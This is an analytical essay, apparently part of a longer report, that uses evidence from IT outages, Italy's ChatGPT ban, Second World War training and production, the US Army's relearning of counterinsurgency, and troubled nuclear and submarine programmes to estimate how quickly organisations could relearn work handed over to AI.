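Some services have no manual version that can handle the usual load. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the country. A router that a contractor had installed at a radio site in Arkansas had flooded the network with connection requests and interfered with controllers' communication with aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. The FAA let traffic resume after isolating the faulty equipment. Estimates of cancelled flights range from just over 2,000 in the Hindustan Times to about 12,500 in Protos' *LIVE* (2026).

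Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures that week, as did Workday, which runs payroll and personnel systems for more than 11,500 organisations. Workday's failure began during a test of its own disaster-recovery site. Officials blamed faulty updates and old equipment and denied that there had been a coordinated attack. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that some security experts doubted so many failures could be a coincidence, but International Business Times UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* found that nobody had established a common cause.

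Press accounts of that week mostly describe people waiting for engineers to make repairs. Many of Workday's users could not clock in or deal with payroll. Vanderbilt University, which had suffered a separate cyberattack, warned staff that they might wait several weeks for shared files. The outages show how much American organisations depend on a few systems, but they reveal little about whether people could have done the work themselves.

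### Programmers without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The block was a rare chance to observe a sudden loss of AI, and programmers in neighbouring countries, who kept their access, could serve as a comparison group.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the two groups in a 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used records for more than 8,000 people from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools that bypass internet restrictions, so some of the programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT rather than relearned to work without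 it.

A later analysis by the same researchers, covering more than 36,000 users, gave a different result. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after Italy banned ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The large initial drop is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much programmers depend on AI. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, too short for most professionals to lose much skill, and other AI coding tools remained legal. By 2026 many programmers had delegated far more of their work, so a ban of the same length could have very different effects.

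### Waiting for a system and doing without it

Most of these organisations expected their systems to come back, so they are an uncertain guide to what would happen if a society had to give up AI for years.

In some ways their experience is too encouraging. An organisation that is waiting can postpone work, as Hydro did with invoices and Seattle Children's did with operations, but a hospital cannot postpone surgery indefinitely. Stored information also goes out of date, so the Belgian order book, invaluable in the first days, would have been almost useless once the plant had filled those orders. Hydro's staff also worked around the clock to end the emergency, which people can do for weeks but hardly for years.

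In another way, the outages make relearning look harder than it would be after a permanent loss. An organisation that expects its computers back next week has little reason to hire clerks, redesign its forms or retrain its staff. A hospital that knew its electronic records were gone for good would do all of these things, and after a year it would probably treat more patients, more safely, than in its first week on paper. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay measured death rates at the start of a return to paper, when staff have had the least practice.

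Outages are better evidence about buffer time than about relearning. Hydro and the Ukrainian distributors had skills and equipment in reserve, which they used to keep essential work going while specialists repaired the rest. The Finnish accountants had to work without their program. With expert help, and while most of the firm's other work continued as usual, they took about two years to make clear progress on one specialised task.

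All of these organisations also predated the automation they lost. Hydro's retirees remembered a paper system, and Ukraine's substations still had manual controls. A firm that had used AI from its first day would have no earlier routine to return to, so it would have to design a new one while training people to follow it.

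## How fast did wartime economies train people for unfamiliar work?

During the Second World War, American industry had to design new routines while training people to follow them. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, studied 11,575 firms that had war contracts and had asked the government for help with training. In a 2021 draft, they report that 57% of those firms had to start making products that belonged to a different industry. The firms also lost an average of 23% of their workers to conscription and replaced them partly with women, teenagers and older people.

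American wartime production is the strongest precedent for the idea that a society could take its work back from AI. The new workers were learning their jobs for the first time, yet the country built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and the end of the war. A society giving up AI would have the advantage of at least some people who were once expert in the work.

### Teaching supervisors to teach

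Training Within Industry, a US government service that ran from August 1940 to September 1945, taught supervisors how to train their own recruits. The motto of its Job Instruction course was "If the worker hasn't learned, the instructor hasn't taught." Supervisors learned to break a job into small steps and to note the key points of each step and the reasons for them. The supervisor then showed a recruit the job while explaining it, watched the recruit try it, and gradually stopped helping.

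The method dated from the First World War. In 1917 a government shipping agency wanted ten times as many shipyard workers and hired Charles Allen, a vocational instructor from Massachusetts, who reduced teaching to four steps: show, tell, do, check.

Each course took ten hours, in five meetings of at most ten people. Besides Job Instruction, there was one course on managing staff and another on improving working methods. Most instructors were business people on loan from their employers, and they qualified by taking a 50-hour course. The service had wanted every instructor to teach all three courses, but to save time it trained each in only one.

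If an instructor taught ten supervisors a week and each supervisor then trained 20 recruits, ten weeks of classes would lead to 2,000 trained recruits. By the end of the war, the service had certified over 1.6 million people in more than 16,500 plants. Most were supervisors and managers who had spent ten hours in class per course, so the total does not show how many people learned a trade.

The service never had enough instructors, and 48% of the firms that applied received no training. Which firms missed out depended mostly on where instructors were available, so Bianchi and Giorcelli could use the untrained firms as a comparison group. Within a year of training, the trained firms had 5.3% higher sales and 6% higher productivity than the others. After ten years the differences were 16% and 27%. The gains persisted even though many of the trained managers left after the war, which suggests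 that firms had built the methods into their routines. A later paper, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions: A Comment*, reproduced the main findings.

However, most of this training came too late to explain the surge in war production. Only 8% of the trained firms had received a course before 1943, and mobilisation peaked in November of that year. A gain of about 6% in the first year is also small compared with the growth in output. The programme is good evidence that a short course can improve a working factory, but most American factories had already switched to war work without it.

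### Engineers and radio technicians

The government also paid colleges to teach technical subjects to civilians. Congress approved the first funds on 9 October 1940, and classes began two months later. About 121,000 people enrolled by June 1941 and nearly 450,000 the following year. By June 1945, 227 colleges and universities had taught close to 1.8 million students in engineering, science and management. The chief metallurgist of Republic Steel, a large steelmaker, said that about 75% of its new professionals had trained through the programme.

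Each course covered one body of practical knowledge, and most colleges gave no academic credit, mainly because the courses contained little theory. Many of the students who went on to engineering jobs already had a background in science or mathematics. In a ten-week electronics course at the University of Pennsylvania in 1941, 16 of the 30 students had doctorates.

The Navy needed people with deeper skills. When the United States entered the war, the Navy had over 200,000 personnel but only a few hundred radio technicians, few of whom knew anything about radar. It approved a training plan on 7 January 1942 and opened a trial school in Chicago five days later. Six colleges began teaching in March.

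In its later form, the programme started with four weeks of preparation. Students then spent 12 weeks on the main topics of the first two years of an electrical engineering degree, with eight hours of classes a day and at least four hours of study each evening. The last stage, on the Navy's secret equipment, took at least 24 weeks. A complete beginner needed about nine months to become a technician. About 30,000 people had finished the programme by the end of 1945.

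Those nine months were enough only for unusually able students. An estimated half a million people took the entrance test. About 40% of those admitted to the preparatory month completed it, about 80% of those who did passed the college stage, and probably 90–95% of that group passed the last stage, so only about three in ten of those who started became technicians. One study found that people who completed the first month had, on average, a year and a half of college education and scored in the top 2% of the country on intelligence tests.

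The Navy also had plenty of teachers. It had run a radio school since 1924, and the draft had emptied the engineering colleges, so professors had time to spare. An experimental television station in Chicago lent its engineers to the trial school. When the Navy opened an advanced school on Treasure Island in San Francisco Bay, about a quarter of the first class were amateur radio operators, and many early graduates immediately became instructors. A country where AI had done most of the technical work for a generation might have far fewer hobbyists and professors to call on.

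### The learning curve

Factories went on improving after their workers had been through training. Engineers and economists describe the improvement with the learning curve:

hours for unit n = a × n^(−b)

Here *a* is the number of hours the first unit takes, and *b* determines how quickly the hours fall. If labour falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, *b* is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A shipyard that needed 1,000,000 hours for its first ship would then progress as follows:

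| Ship | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 640,000 |
| 8 | 512,000 |
| 16 | about 410,000 |
| 32 | about 328,000 |
| 64 | about 262,000 |

The yard's second ship takes 200,000 fewer hours than its first, but after ship 64 the yard has to build 64 more to cut the hours per ship by another 20%. Its progress depends on how many ships it has built, so the time it needs depends on how fast it builds them. At one ship a week, the yard reaches its 64th in about 15 months. At one a year, it takes 63 years. Huge orders therefore helped wartime yards learn quickly, and a society would relearn a rarely used skill much more slowly.

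The standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel of which American yards built 2,710. The first took 244 days to complete in 1941, and by 1943 the typical ship took about 40. These figures exaggerate the learning, because a yard can finish a ship sooner by assigning more people to it. Labour hours per ship also fell steeply, but Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records of the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of their ships to show that learning was not the only reason. Better equipment, such as cranes, reduces the hours needed even if workers learn nothing, and his estimates of the rate of learning changed when he took the investment into account. He also found that the yards had achieved part of the apparent gain in productivity by building lower-quality ships.

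For aircraft, the difficulty is that the government gave its orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so a plant might have built many aircraft because it was already efficient, rather than becoming efficient by building many. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) avoided this problem by using changes in demand that had nothing to do with a particular plant, such as the rise in orders at every bomber plant when commanders wanted more bombers. He found that each additional 1% of demand raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of 1%, and that the gains were larger in plants already working close to capacity.

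This is some of the best evidence that people learn fast when they must. Ilzetzki also describes how the plants did it. Before the war, they built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications. During the war, they moved to production lines with interchangeable parts, gave more work to subcontractors, and tried to reduce absenteeism. The military agreed to buy standard models and altered them afterwards at separate centres.

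A production line reduces what each worker has to know. Someone who fitted the same few parts all day could learn the job quickly without being able to build an aircraft, so wartime training times are a poor guide to how long it takes to learn a whole trade. Some of the work people now leave to AI could probably be divided in the same way. For example, a hospital might train one group of staff to screen a single type of scan. Diagnosing a patient and choosing the next test would be harder to divide.

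New workers can also learn quickly by joining people who already know the job. Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* describes a study of a modern car plant by the economists Levitt, List and Syverson. Average defects per car fell by more than 80% in the eight weeks after the first shift began a new production process. A second shift spent a week watching the first, started work seven weeks after it, and did not begin with a high defect rate. The second shift seems to have learned in a week much of what the first had taken nearly two months to work out, but it could do so only because it had an experienced shift to watch.

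### How long mobilisation took

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. According to Ilzetzki, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build that many. The aircraft industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

The speed of American mobilisation depends on when one starts counting. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Manufacturers had completed only one in twelve of the war's aircraft by then. Mobilisation peaked in November 1943, so most of it took place in under two years, but the peak came three and a half years after Roosevelt announced his goal.

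The early period mattered even though it produced few weapons. Before Pearl Harbor, British and French orders were already paying for new plants, and both civilian training programmes had been running for about a year. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were already scarce enough to be rationed, though goods in general were not. A country with no warning would have to do all this preparation after the emergency began.

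The United States also started with a large industrial base. The firms that applied to Training Within Industry had employed about 12 million people in 1939, roughly 40% of the manufacturing workforce. Field estimates that government-owned plant and machinery increased the country's manufacturing capital by about 8% in 1941 and 50% in 1944. Recruits therefore had machines to train on and experienced colleagues to teach them.

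### Did productivity fall?

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing became less efficient during the war. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. It had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. He estimates that it then fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, which would leave it about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941. From 1941 to 1945, he estimates that it fell by 5.1% a year.

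Field accepts that workers and plants learned, but he argues that most of what they learned applied to one product, and that the products kept changing. He imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at a falling cost, then stops to retool for the newer B-29, which costs far more at first but also becomes cheaper to build. Costs would be falling at almost any moment except the changeover, yet the economy might be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning. According to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), learning by doing raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but by too little to make up for the sharp drop of the year before, and another round of product changes brought a further decline in 1944.

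Field says the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical, and acknowledges that the wartime figures are uncertain because about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price. The B-29, for example, cost about three times as much as the B-24, and how much of that increase counts as inflation depends on how much better the aircraft was. Field gives more weight to comparing 1941 with 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years.

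His argument is compatible with Ilzetzki's. Ilzetzki measured the hours a plant needed to build a particular model of aircraft, and those hours could fall while the whole sector lost efficiency by switching from one product to another.

A society that stopped using AI would be changing how it did many kinds of work at once, so its efficiency would probably drop before any learning made up for it. In an emergency, though, output may matter more than efficiency. American war production grew enormously whether or not Field is right, because the country put far more people, machines and money into it. Government consumption and investment rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945. The same approach would work after a loss of AI only if enough people were available to do the work AI had been doing. Much of the wartime learning had little use afterwards because factories stopped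 making most of the products it applied to, which exposed it to organisational forgetting.

### Shells and drones since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 forced Western countries to expand an ammunition industry that they had allowed to shrink. The US Army aimed to raise production of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. It was making 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). The Army confirmed in July that the figure had not changed, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. After about four years, output was roughly two and a half times its starting level and little more than a third of the target.

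The main obstacle was the metal body of the shell. The Army spent $469 million on a highly automated plant in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 and was supposed to make 30,000 bodies a month. By March 2026 it had not produced one that met the contract's specifications. To save time, the contractor had bought equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the newer M795. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general criticised Army officials for accepting that risk. Under an agreement announced in July 2026, the contractor is to finish the project with its own money. Portal Obronny reports that under the revised plan Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers another 9,000, probably not until the end of 2028.

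Another Army project has gone even worse. According to *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026), the contractor for a new 120 mm tank round had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026.

The shell programme is a weak test of how fast people can learn, because equipment held it back more than a shortage of trained workers did. The United States also converted far less of its civilian industry to war production than it had in 1942. But the programme is evidence against the assumption that money and an urgent need are enough. The Army had working plants, a long-established product and billions of dollars, yet its attempt to save time in Texas delayed it by at least two years.

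The European Union also missed its first deadline for supplying Ukraine with artillery rounds. In March 2023 it promised a million within a year, but in January 2024 its foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said it would have delivered just over half by the deadline.

Ukraine's drone industry grew much faster. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that the country would make a million drones in 2024, and by the government's own count it made more than two million. Most were small and cheap, and workers in small workshops could quickly learn to assemble them from commercial parts, many of which came from Chinese factories that already mass-produced them.

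## How did the US military relearn counterinsurgency?

Within months of invading Iraq in spring 2003, American troops faced an insurgency, a kind of war their army had stopped preparing for about thirty years earlier. *Counterinsurgency* is the effort to defeat an armed rebellion whose fighters hide among civilians. Soldiers have to fight the rebels, protect the population, win its cooperation and build up local forces. Much of this depends on judgement about particular people and places, so the Army could not divide it into simple, repeated tasks as the wartime aircraft plants had done with assembly.

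### What the Army put aside after Vietnam

The Army once had a good deal of counterinsurgency experience. In the early 1960s, its advisers worked inside South Vietnamese headquarters and divisions, where they learned about local culture and counterinsurgency theory, according to Modern War Institute's *Gone but Not Forgotten*. Their work became secondary after 1965, when President Johnson sent in large combat forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* describes how General William Westmoreland replaced a strategy of keeping insurgents out of populated areas with "search and destroy", though some counterinsurgency programmes continued.

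After the Vietnam War, the Army prepared mainly for a large conventional war in Europe. Crane (2011) writes in *Learning Under Fire!* that in the mid-1970s the Army told its schools to throw away their counterinsurgency files. General Jack Keane later said, "We purged ourselves of everything that had to do with irregular warfare" (quoted by Nagl in *The Evolution and Importance of Army/Marine Corps Field Manual 3-24, Counterinsurgency*).

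Keane was exaggerating a little. *Learning to Forget* (Fitzgerald 2013) traces a revival of interest in counterinsurgency during the Reagan years, which Crane attributes to the conflicts in Nicaragua and El Salvador. But the Army's doctrine (its official guidance on how to fight) in that period relied on small teams of advisers, mostly from Special Forces. After the military set up a separate Special Operations Command in 1987, the regular Army had even less reason to study counterinsurgency. By 2003 its main operations manual had one page on the subject.

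Many officers also assumed that civilian agencies would deal with unrest after a war, and were shocked when none arrived, according to *#Reviewing Lifting the Fog of Peace* (2017), The Strategy Bridge's review of a book by Janine Davidson. So the regular Army had delegated the skill, partly to specialists and partly to organisations that did not have it. Conrad Crane, a retired officer and historian, warned after the attacks of September 2001 that the Army was unprepared for counterinsurgency, but few people listened, according to the publisher's summary of his book *Cassandra in Oz* (2016).

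### From the invasion to the surge

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2003 | The United States and its allies invade Iraq |
| Late summer 2003 | The insurgency begins |
| October 2004 | The Army issues an interim counterinsurgency manual |
| 2005 | Colonel H.R. McMaster tries newer methods in Tal Afar |
| Late 2005 | A team begins work on a full manual |
| Autumn 2006 | Colonel Sean MacFarland forms an alliance with a Sunni tribe in Ramadi |
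| December 2006 | The Army and Marine Corps publish Field Manual 3-24, *Counterinsurgency* |
| January 2007 | President Bush announces the "surge" of about 30,000 more troops |
| May 2007 | American military deaths peak at 126 in a month |
| December 2007 | The monthly figure falls to 23 |
| 2008–09 | The United States reinforces its troops in Afghanistan |

Some commanders adapted before they had any doctrine to follow. In Mosul in 2003, General David Petraeus concentrated on the local economy and government, and asked his soldiers what they had done for the people of Iraq that day. McMaster's experiment in Tal Afar came two years later. But *Testing the Surge* reports that most units lived in large fortified bases, patrolled in vehicles and tried to hand security over to Iraqi forces. In 2007 Petraeus took command of the war and required every unit to set up small bases in neighbourhoods,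 patrol on foot and protect civilians directly.

The Army wrote new doctrine quickly once it had decided to do so. Its leaders did not conclude that they needed new guidance until the summer of 2004, about a year into the insurgency, but they had an interim manual, mainly on tactics, by October. Petraeus, who had taken over the Army's doctrine centre at Fort Leavenworth, then asked Crane to lead a team to write a replacement. The team produced a first draft in two months. It sent a later draft to the field in June 2006, received more than 4,000 comments from soldiers and Marines, and published the final version that December, a little over a year after starting.

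Retraining overlapped with the writing of the counterinsurgency manual. From late 2005 Petraeus changed officer courses and the scenarios at training centres such as Fort Irwin in California. Crane gives no figures for how long a unit took to become competent, but up to two years passed after McMaster's experiment before similar methods came into general use.

Recorded attacks and other violent incidents began to fall in May 2007, five months after the manual came out and nearly four years after the insurgency began. The Army therefore took about three and a quarter years to regain a full doctrine, and between three and four years to see better results, whatever caused them. Noticing the problem and deciding to act took about a year of that time.

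Biddle and colleagues' casualty figures imply that roughly 70 American service members died a month on average from 2004 to mid-2007, or about 3,000 in all. Many more Iraqis died. Better methods would not have saved all of these people, but the military also learned from the fighting that killed them. Crane considers the experience of troops in Iraq and Afghanistan the most important influence on the manual, and the troops gained that experience by fighting an enemy who exploited their mistakes.

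The Army had a large budget, a school system and a permanent staff at Fort Leavenworth to write doctrine. A profession that had left its work to AI might have no comparable schools or staff, and would have to create them before it could retrain its members.

### Where the knowledge came from

The team writing the manual could work quickly because other people had preserved knowledge that the Army had discarded. Nagl, an Army officer who helped write it, thinks no book influenced the manual more than *Counterinsurgency Warfare* by David Galula, a Frenchman who had fought in Algeria. Nagl had written a book comparing Vietnam with Britain's campaign in Malaya, and he names several analysts who, after the Cold War, had urged the Army to take up counterinsurgency. The Marine Corps still had a manual on small wars, based on its interventions in the Caribbean and Central America before the Second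 World War.

Allied armies also helped. British doctrine writers were too busy to be co-authors, but the team consulted them often. An article by David Kilcullen, an Australian expert, became the basis of the manual's practical guide for junior leaders. In February 2006 Petraeus brought veterans, diplomats, academics, journalists and human rights advocates to Fort Leavenworth to criticise the draft, chapter by chapter. Sarah Sewall, who ran a human rights centre at Harvard, gave a long presentation that the writers condensed into one of the manual's nine "paradoxes", which illustrate how counterinsurgency differs from conventional war. Her paradox was that the more successful a campaign becomes, the less force soldiers can use and the more risk they must accept.

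The Army could therefore draw on several intact sectors, where some people could explain in person how the old lessons applied. A few dozen experts were enough to write a book, but training the rest of the Army also required the schools and exercise centres, which had stayed open to teach conventional war and could change what they taught.

A drawback of relying on old knowledge is that an institution in a hurry to relearn may adopt the first good account it finds and stop looking for others. In *A Strategy of Tactics*, Gentile (2009) objects that the manual largely restated ideas from campaigns against Communist and nationalist rebels some fifty years earlier and gave more limited approaches only one five-line paragraph. Between 1976 and 1982, the Army's professional journal published more than 110 articles challenging the doctrine of the day, but he saw no comparable debate in the nearly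 three years after the new manual appeared.

### Did relearning reduce the violence?

Colonel Gian Gentile commanded a cavalry squadron in west Baghdad in 2006, before the surge. In World Politics Review's *The Limits of the Surge*, he said that his soldiers had already been protecting civilians, improving services and supporting local government. In his view, the only significant change in 2007 was greater use of small outposts, and Baghdad had too few of them to explain the fall in violence. If he is right, the Army had relearned much of the skill before the new manual, but violence had still worsened.

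Gentile suggests instead that the Sunni insurgents may have lost the will to fight before the surge took full effect. Shia militias and the Shia-led government were attacking them, and their former ally, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had turned on their community. Many changed sides in a movement called the Awakening. American forces paid members $300 a month to defend their areas, and by the end of 2007 these "Sons of Iraq" numbered about 100,000. Gentile accepts that the surge contributed but calls it hubris to give American action most of the credit. *Misreading the History of the Iraq War* (Small Wars Journal, 2008), a reply to Gentile, suggests that his command in 2006 had coloured his view.

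Biddle and colleagues tested the competing explanations with 193,264 incident reports and interviews with 70 officers. For 38 areas of Iraq, they compared the trends in violence in the three months before and the three months after the local Sons of Iraq formed. Measured as a percentage of each area's worst month, violence fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month beforehand and 5.8 afterwards. The trend improved in 24 areas, as one would expect if the surge needed the Sons of Iraq's help. Only three areas clearly supported the idea that the surge had been enough without them, and the other eleven were ambiguous. The researchers estimate that, at the earlier rate, violence would have been no lower when the surge ended in July 2008 than in mid-2006.

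They also argue that the Awakening needed the surge, because at least four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides had failed. In 2004 a large tribe in western Iraq offered to fight al-Qaeda, but the Americans assigned only about a dozen Special Forces soldiers to work with it. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen and the alliance collapsed. In late 2005, seventeen tribal elders formed a council to support the Americans, and within about two months al-Qaeda had killed almost half of them. MacFarland succeeded in Ramadi in 2006 because his troops protected the tribe that joined them.

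Other researchers read the incident data differently. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If so, the surge cannot have started the decline. Biddle and colleagues found that violence was still rising in half of their 38 areas when the Sons of Iraq formed there, mostly in 2007.

Even if Biddle and colleagues are right, their findings show less about relearning than the popular story of the surge suggests. The extra troops and the new methods arrived together in most of Iraq, and the researchers conclude only that at least one of them was necessary. MacFarland's success is the best evidence for the methods because it came before the reinforcements, but he also had a tribe that wanted to change sides. The new methods probably helped the Army take advantage of an opportunity it had not created and had missed several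 times before.

### The same doctrine in Afghanistan

An institution has *regained a doctrine* when it can again write down and teach what it once knew, and has *regained performance* when its people can again get the results they need. The Army already had the doctrine when it began reinforcing Afghanistan in 2008–09. Petraeus acknowledged that Afghanistan was very different from Iraq but said that the principles learned in Iraq applied there too. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2009, told his troops that success depended on protecting civilians rather than on how many enemies they killed.

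The Taliban retook Afghanistan in August 2021, nearly fifteen years after the manual appeared. Biddle and colleagues had cautioned in 2012 that Afghanistan had produced nothing like the Awakening. The local militias that the Americans were arming there were mostly villagers, who lacked the experience and inside knowledge of the enemy that former insurgents had brought to the Awakening. The revised manual of 2014, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, states more generally that the outcome of a campaign depends mainly on the host nation and its people.

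Even a skilled army can lose if the government it supports is weak, so this does not prove that American troops were bad at counterinsurgency. But the Army may have relearned how to fight such wars without relearning when to avoid them. Sapolsky argues in *Anatomy of a Bad Idea* that the Army had learned in Vietnam how badly these campaigns go when the enemy has a refuge across the border and the local partners are corrupt and incompetent. Both conditions applied in Afghanistan. An organisation that relearns a skill in a hurry will look for instructions first and can easily overlook its predecessors' warnings.

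### Is the Army forgetting again?

The Army has since gone back to preparing for large wars. MacKay's *Learning to Forget Lessons from Counterinsurgency* cites a commentator who counted 17 mentions of Ukraine and none of Afghanistan in a new edition of the Army's main operations manual.

The clearest recent evidence comes from the Army's six security force assistance brigades, units of experienced officers and sergeants who train and advise foreign armies. The Army set them up between 2017 and 2020. It announced cuts to their staff in February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Security Force Assistance Brigades (SFABs)*, and in May 2025 it decided to eliminate two of the brigades. It closed the brigades' headquarters on 8 January 2026. *Army Inactivates Security Force Assistance Command* (2026), from the Army's professional association, AUSA, reports that two brigades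 had closed by then, a third was due to close that month and a fourth later in the year. The remaining two cover Latin America and the Indo-Pacific. An Army spokesman told Army Times, in *Army shifts advisory mission to Western Hemisphere Command* (2026), that the cuts were part of building "a leaner, more lethal force".

In his Modern War Institute article, Lieutenant Colonel Jacob Myers compares this with the neglect of advisers in Vietnam after 1965 and expects the Army's adviser academy to close too. He teaches there, so he has a stake in the matter, but the closures themselves are not in doubt. Other parts of counterinsurgency have fared better than advising. In 2025 the Army kept its institute for peacekeeping and stability operations and gave it a new name and a wider mission, as Bortz (2025) reports in *New Name, Expanded Mission for Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*.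 The Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center had more than 2,300 enrolments in its introductory course in fiscal year 2025, according to DVIDS's *Irregular Warfare Center Achieves Milestone Growth in FY25*.

That course is compulsory for special operations students at the Army's staff college, but the centre mentions no requirement for anyone else. The Army seems to be leaving the skill to specialists again, as it did in the 1980s, though this time it has kept the files. In July 2023 its history office still described the 2014 manual as current. The Army still has people who used the doctrine in combat, but fewer each year. A lieutenant who was 24 during the surge is 43 in 2026, and American officers can retire on a pension after twenty years.

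## Why have nuclear construction and naval shipbuilding recovered so slowly?

The US Army, which had kept its schools and staff, took just over three years to regain a counterinsurgency doctrine. Western companies that build nuclear plants and submarines have needed much longer, and some are still struggling after twenty years. Their record is the main evidence against the idea that societies can relearn skills quickly. Most of them lost skill because orders dwindled, not because a machine took over the work, but the effect was similar. Specialists retired, and newcomers had little work to learn from.

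### Four late reactors

| Project | Years since the last comparable start | Planned start-up | Actual start-up | Early cost estimate | Latest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 14 (western Europe) | about 2010 | 2023 | €2.3bn | €9.5bn |
| Flamanville 3, France | 16 | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3bn | €13.2bn |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 35 | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 | about $14bn | over $35bn |
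| Hinkley Point C, Britain (two reactors) | about 30 | 2025 | 2030 (first reactor, forecast) | £18bn | £35bn |

The Finnish and French costs come from *La filière EPR* (2025), by France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, and exclude interest. With financing and other expenses, the auditors put Flamanville's total at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices. The French state electricity company EDF raised its estimate for Hinkley Point C to £35 billion in February 2026, according to AFP's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). That estimate is in 2015 prices, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the final bill will be higher. Britain's previous new reactor, Sizewell B, came online in 1995, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026).

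Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Hinkley Point use the EPR, a large reactor that French and German companies designed together in the 1990s. Vogtle, in Georgia, uses the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and two utilities in South Carolina then abandoned another AP1000 project on which they had spent about $9 billion. Losses at Olkiluoto helped break up Areva, the French company that was building it.

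### Bad welds and inspectors who missed them

In 2019 EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong at Flamanville. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), drew on about seventy interviews and described a general loss of skills. Experienced specialists had retired, and others had not used their expertise for years. EDF had continued to run and maintain dozens of reactors, but this had not preserved the ability to build one.

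Welding was the worst problem. Areva found faults in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and did not finish the repairs until 2015. Bad welds in the brackets of an overhead crane delayed the project by more than a year, because another company had to make replacements. Between 2013 and 2016, contractors welded important steam pipes to a lower standard than EDF had promised France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN. ASN traced those faults to insufficiently tested welding processes, a lack of expertise in using them, and EDF's poor monitoring of its contractors.

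The inspectors had lost skill too. They had certified the crane brackets as sound, and EDF did not announce the problem with the steam pipes until early 2017, up to four years after the work. According to Folz, inspection bodies were often so busy with paperwork that they overlooked the manual work they were meant to watch. An organisation that no longer knows how to do a job may also struggle to recognise bad work, so it takes longer to notice its mistakes. The same could happen to a profession that relied on AI to do and check its work.

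EDF was also out of practice at managing a big project. Flamanville had no full-time director until 2015. When workers poured the first concrete in December 2007, managers thought 40% of the engineering studies were complete and the rest would take three million hours. The studies eventually took well over 20 million hours, and about 4,500 design changes forced contractors to redo finished work.

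The other projects had similar trouble. Finland's nuclear regulator investigated Olkiluoto in 2006 and found that the builders had hired subcontractors with no nuclear experience and had not properly explained the requirements to them. At Vogtle, a factory in Louisiana struggled to make prefabricated sections to nuclear standards, and in 2021 American inspectors found that electricians had installed safety cables too close together.

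### Submarines

The British shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness began its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and its first Astute-class submarine in 2001, and cut most of its workforce in between. John Schank and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied the Astute programme in 2011 and found that the Ministry of Defence had also lost expertise. The ministry had left most of the responsibility for design to the contractor, which had too few experienced submarine designers and was using unfamiliar design software.

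In 2003 the British government agreed to add about £430 million to the *Astute* submarine contract, and the builder, BAE Systems, accepted £250 million of the extra cost. The rescue also relied on the American submarine industry, which was still intact. Electric Boat sent experienced designers and managers to Barrow, where they helped finish the design and introduced better ways of fitting out sections of the hull. *Astute* joined the fleet in 2010, about five years late.

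Later boats were not built any faster. *Astute* took about nine and a half years from keel laying to commissioning, while the sixth boat, *Agamemnon*, took about twelve and was commissioned in September 2025. The government had deliberately slowed the programme, partly to save money in the short term and partly to give the yard work until the next class was ready, so the longer build does not mean that the yard had become less skilled.

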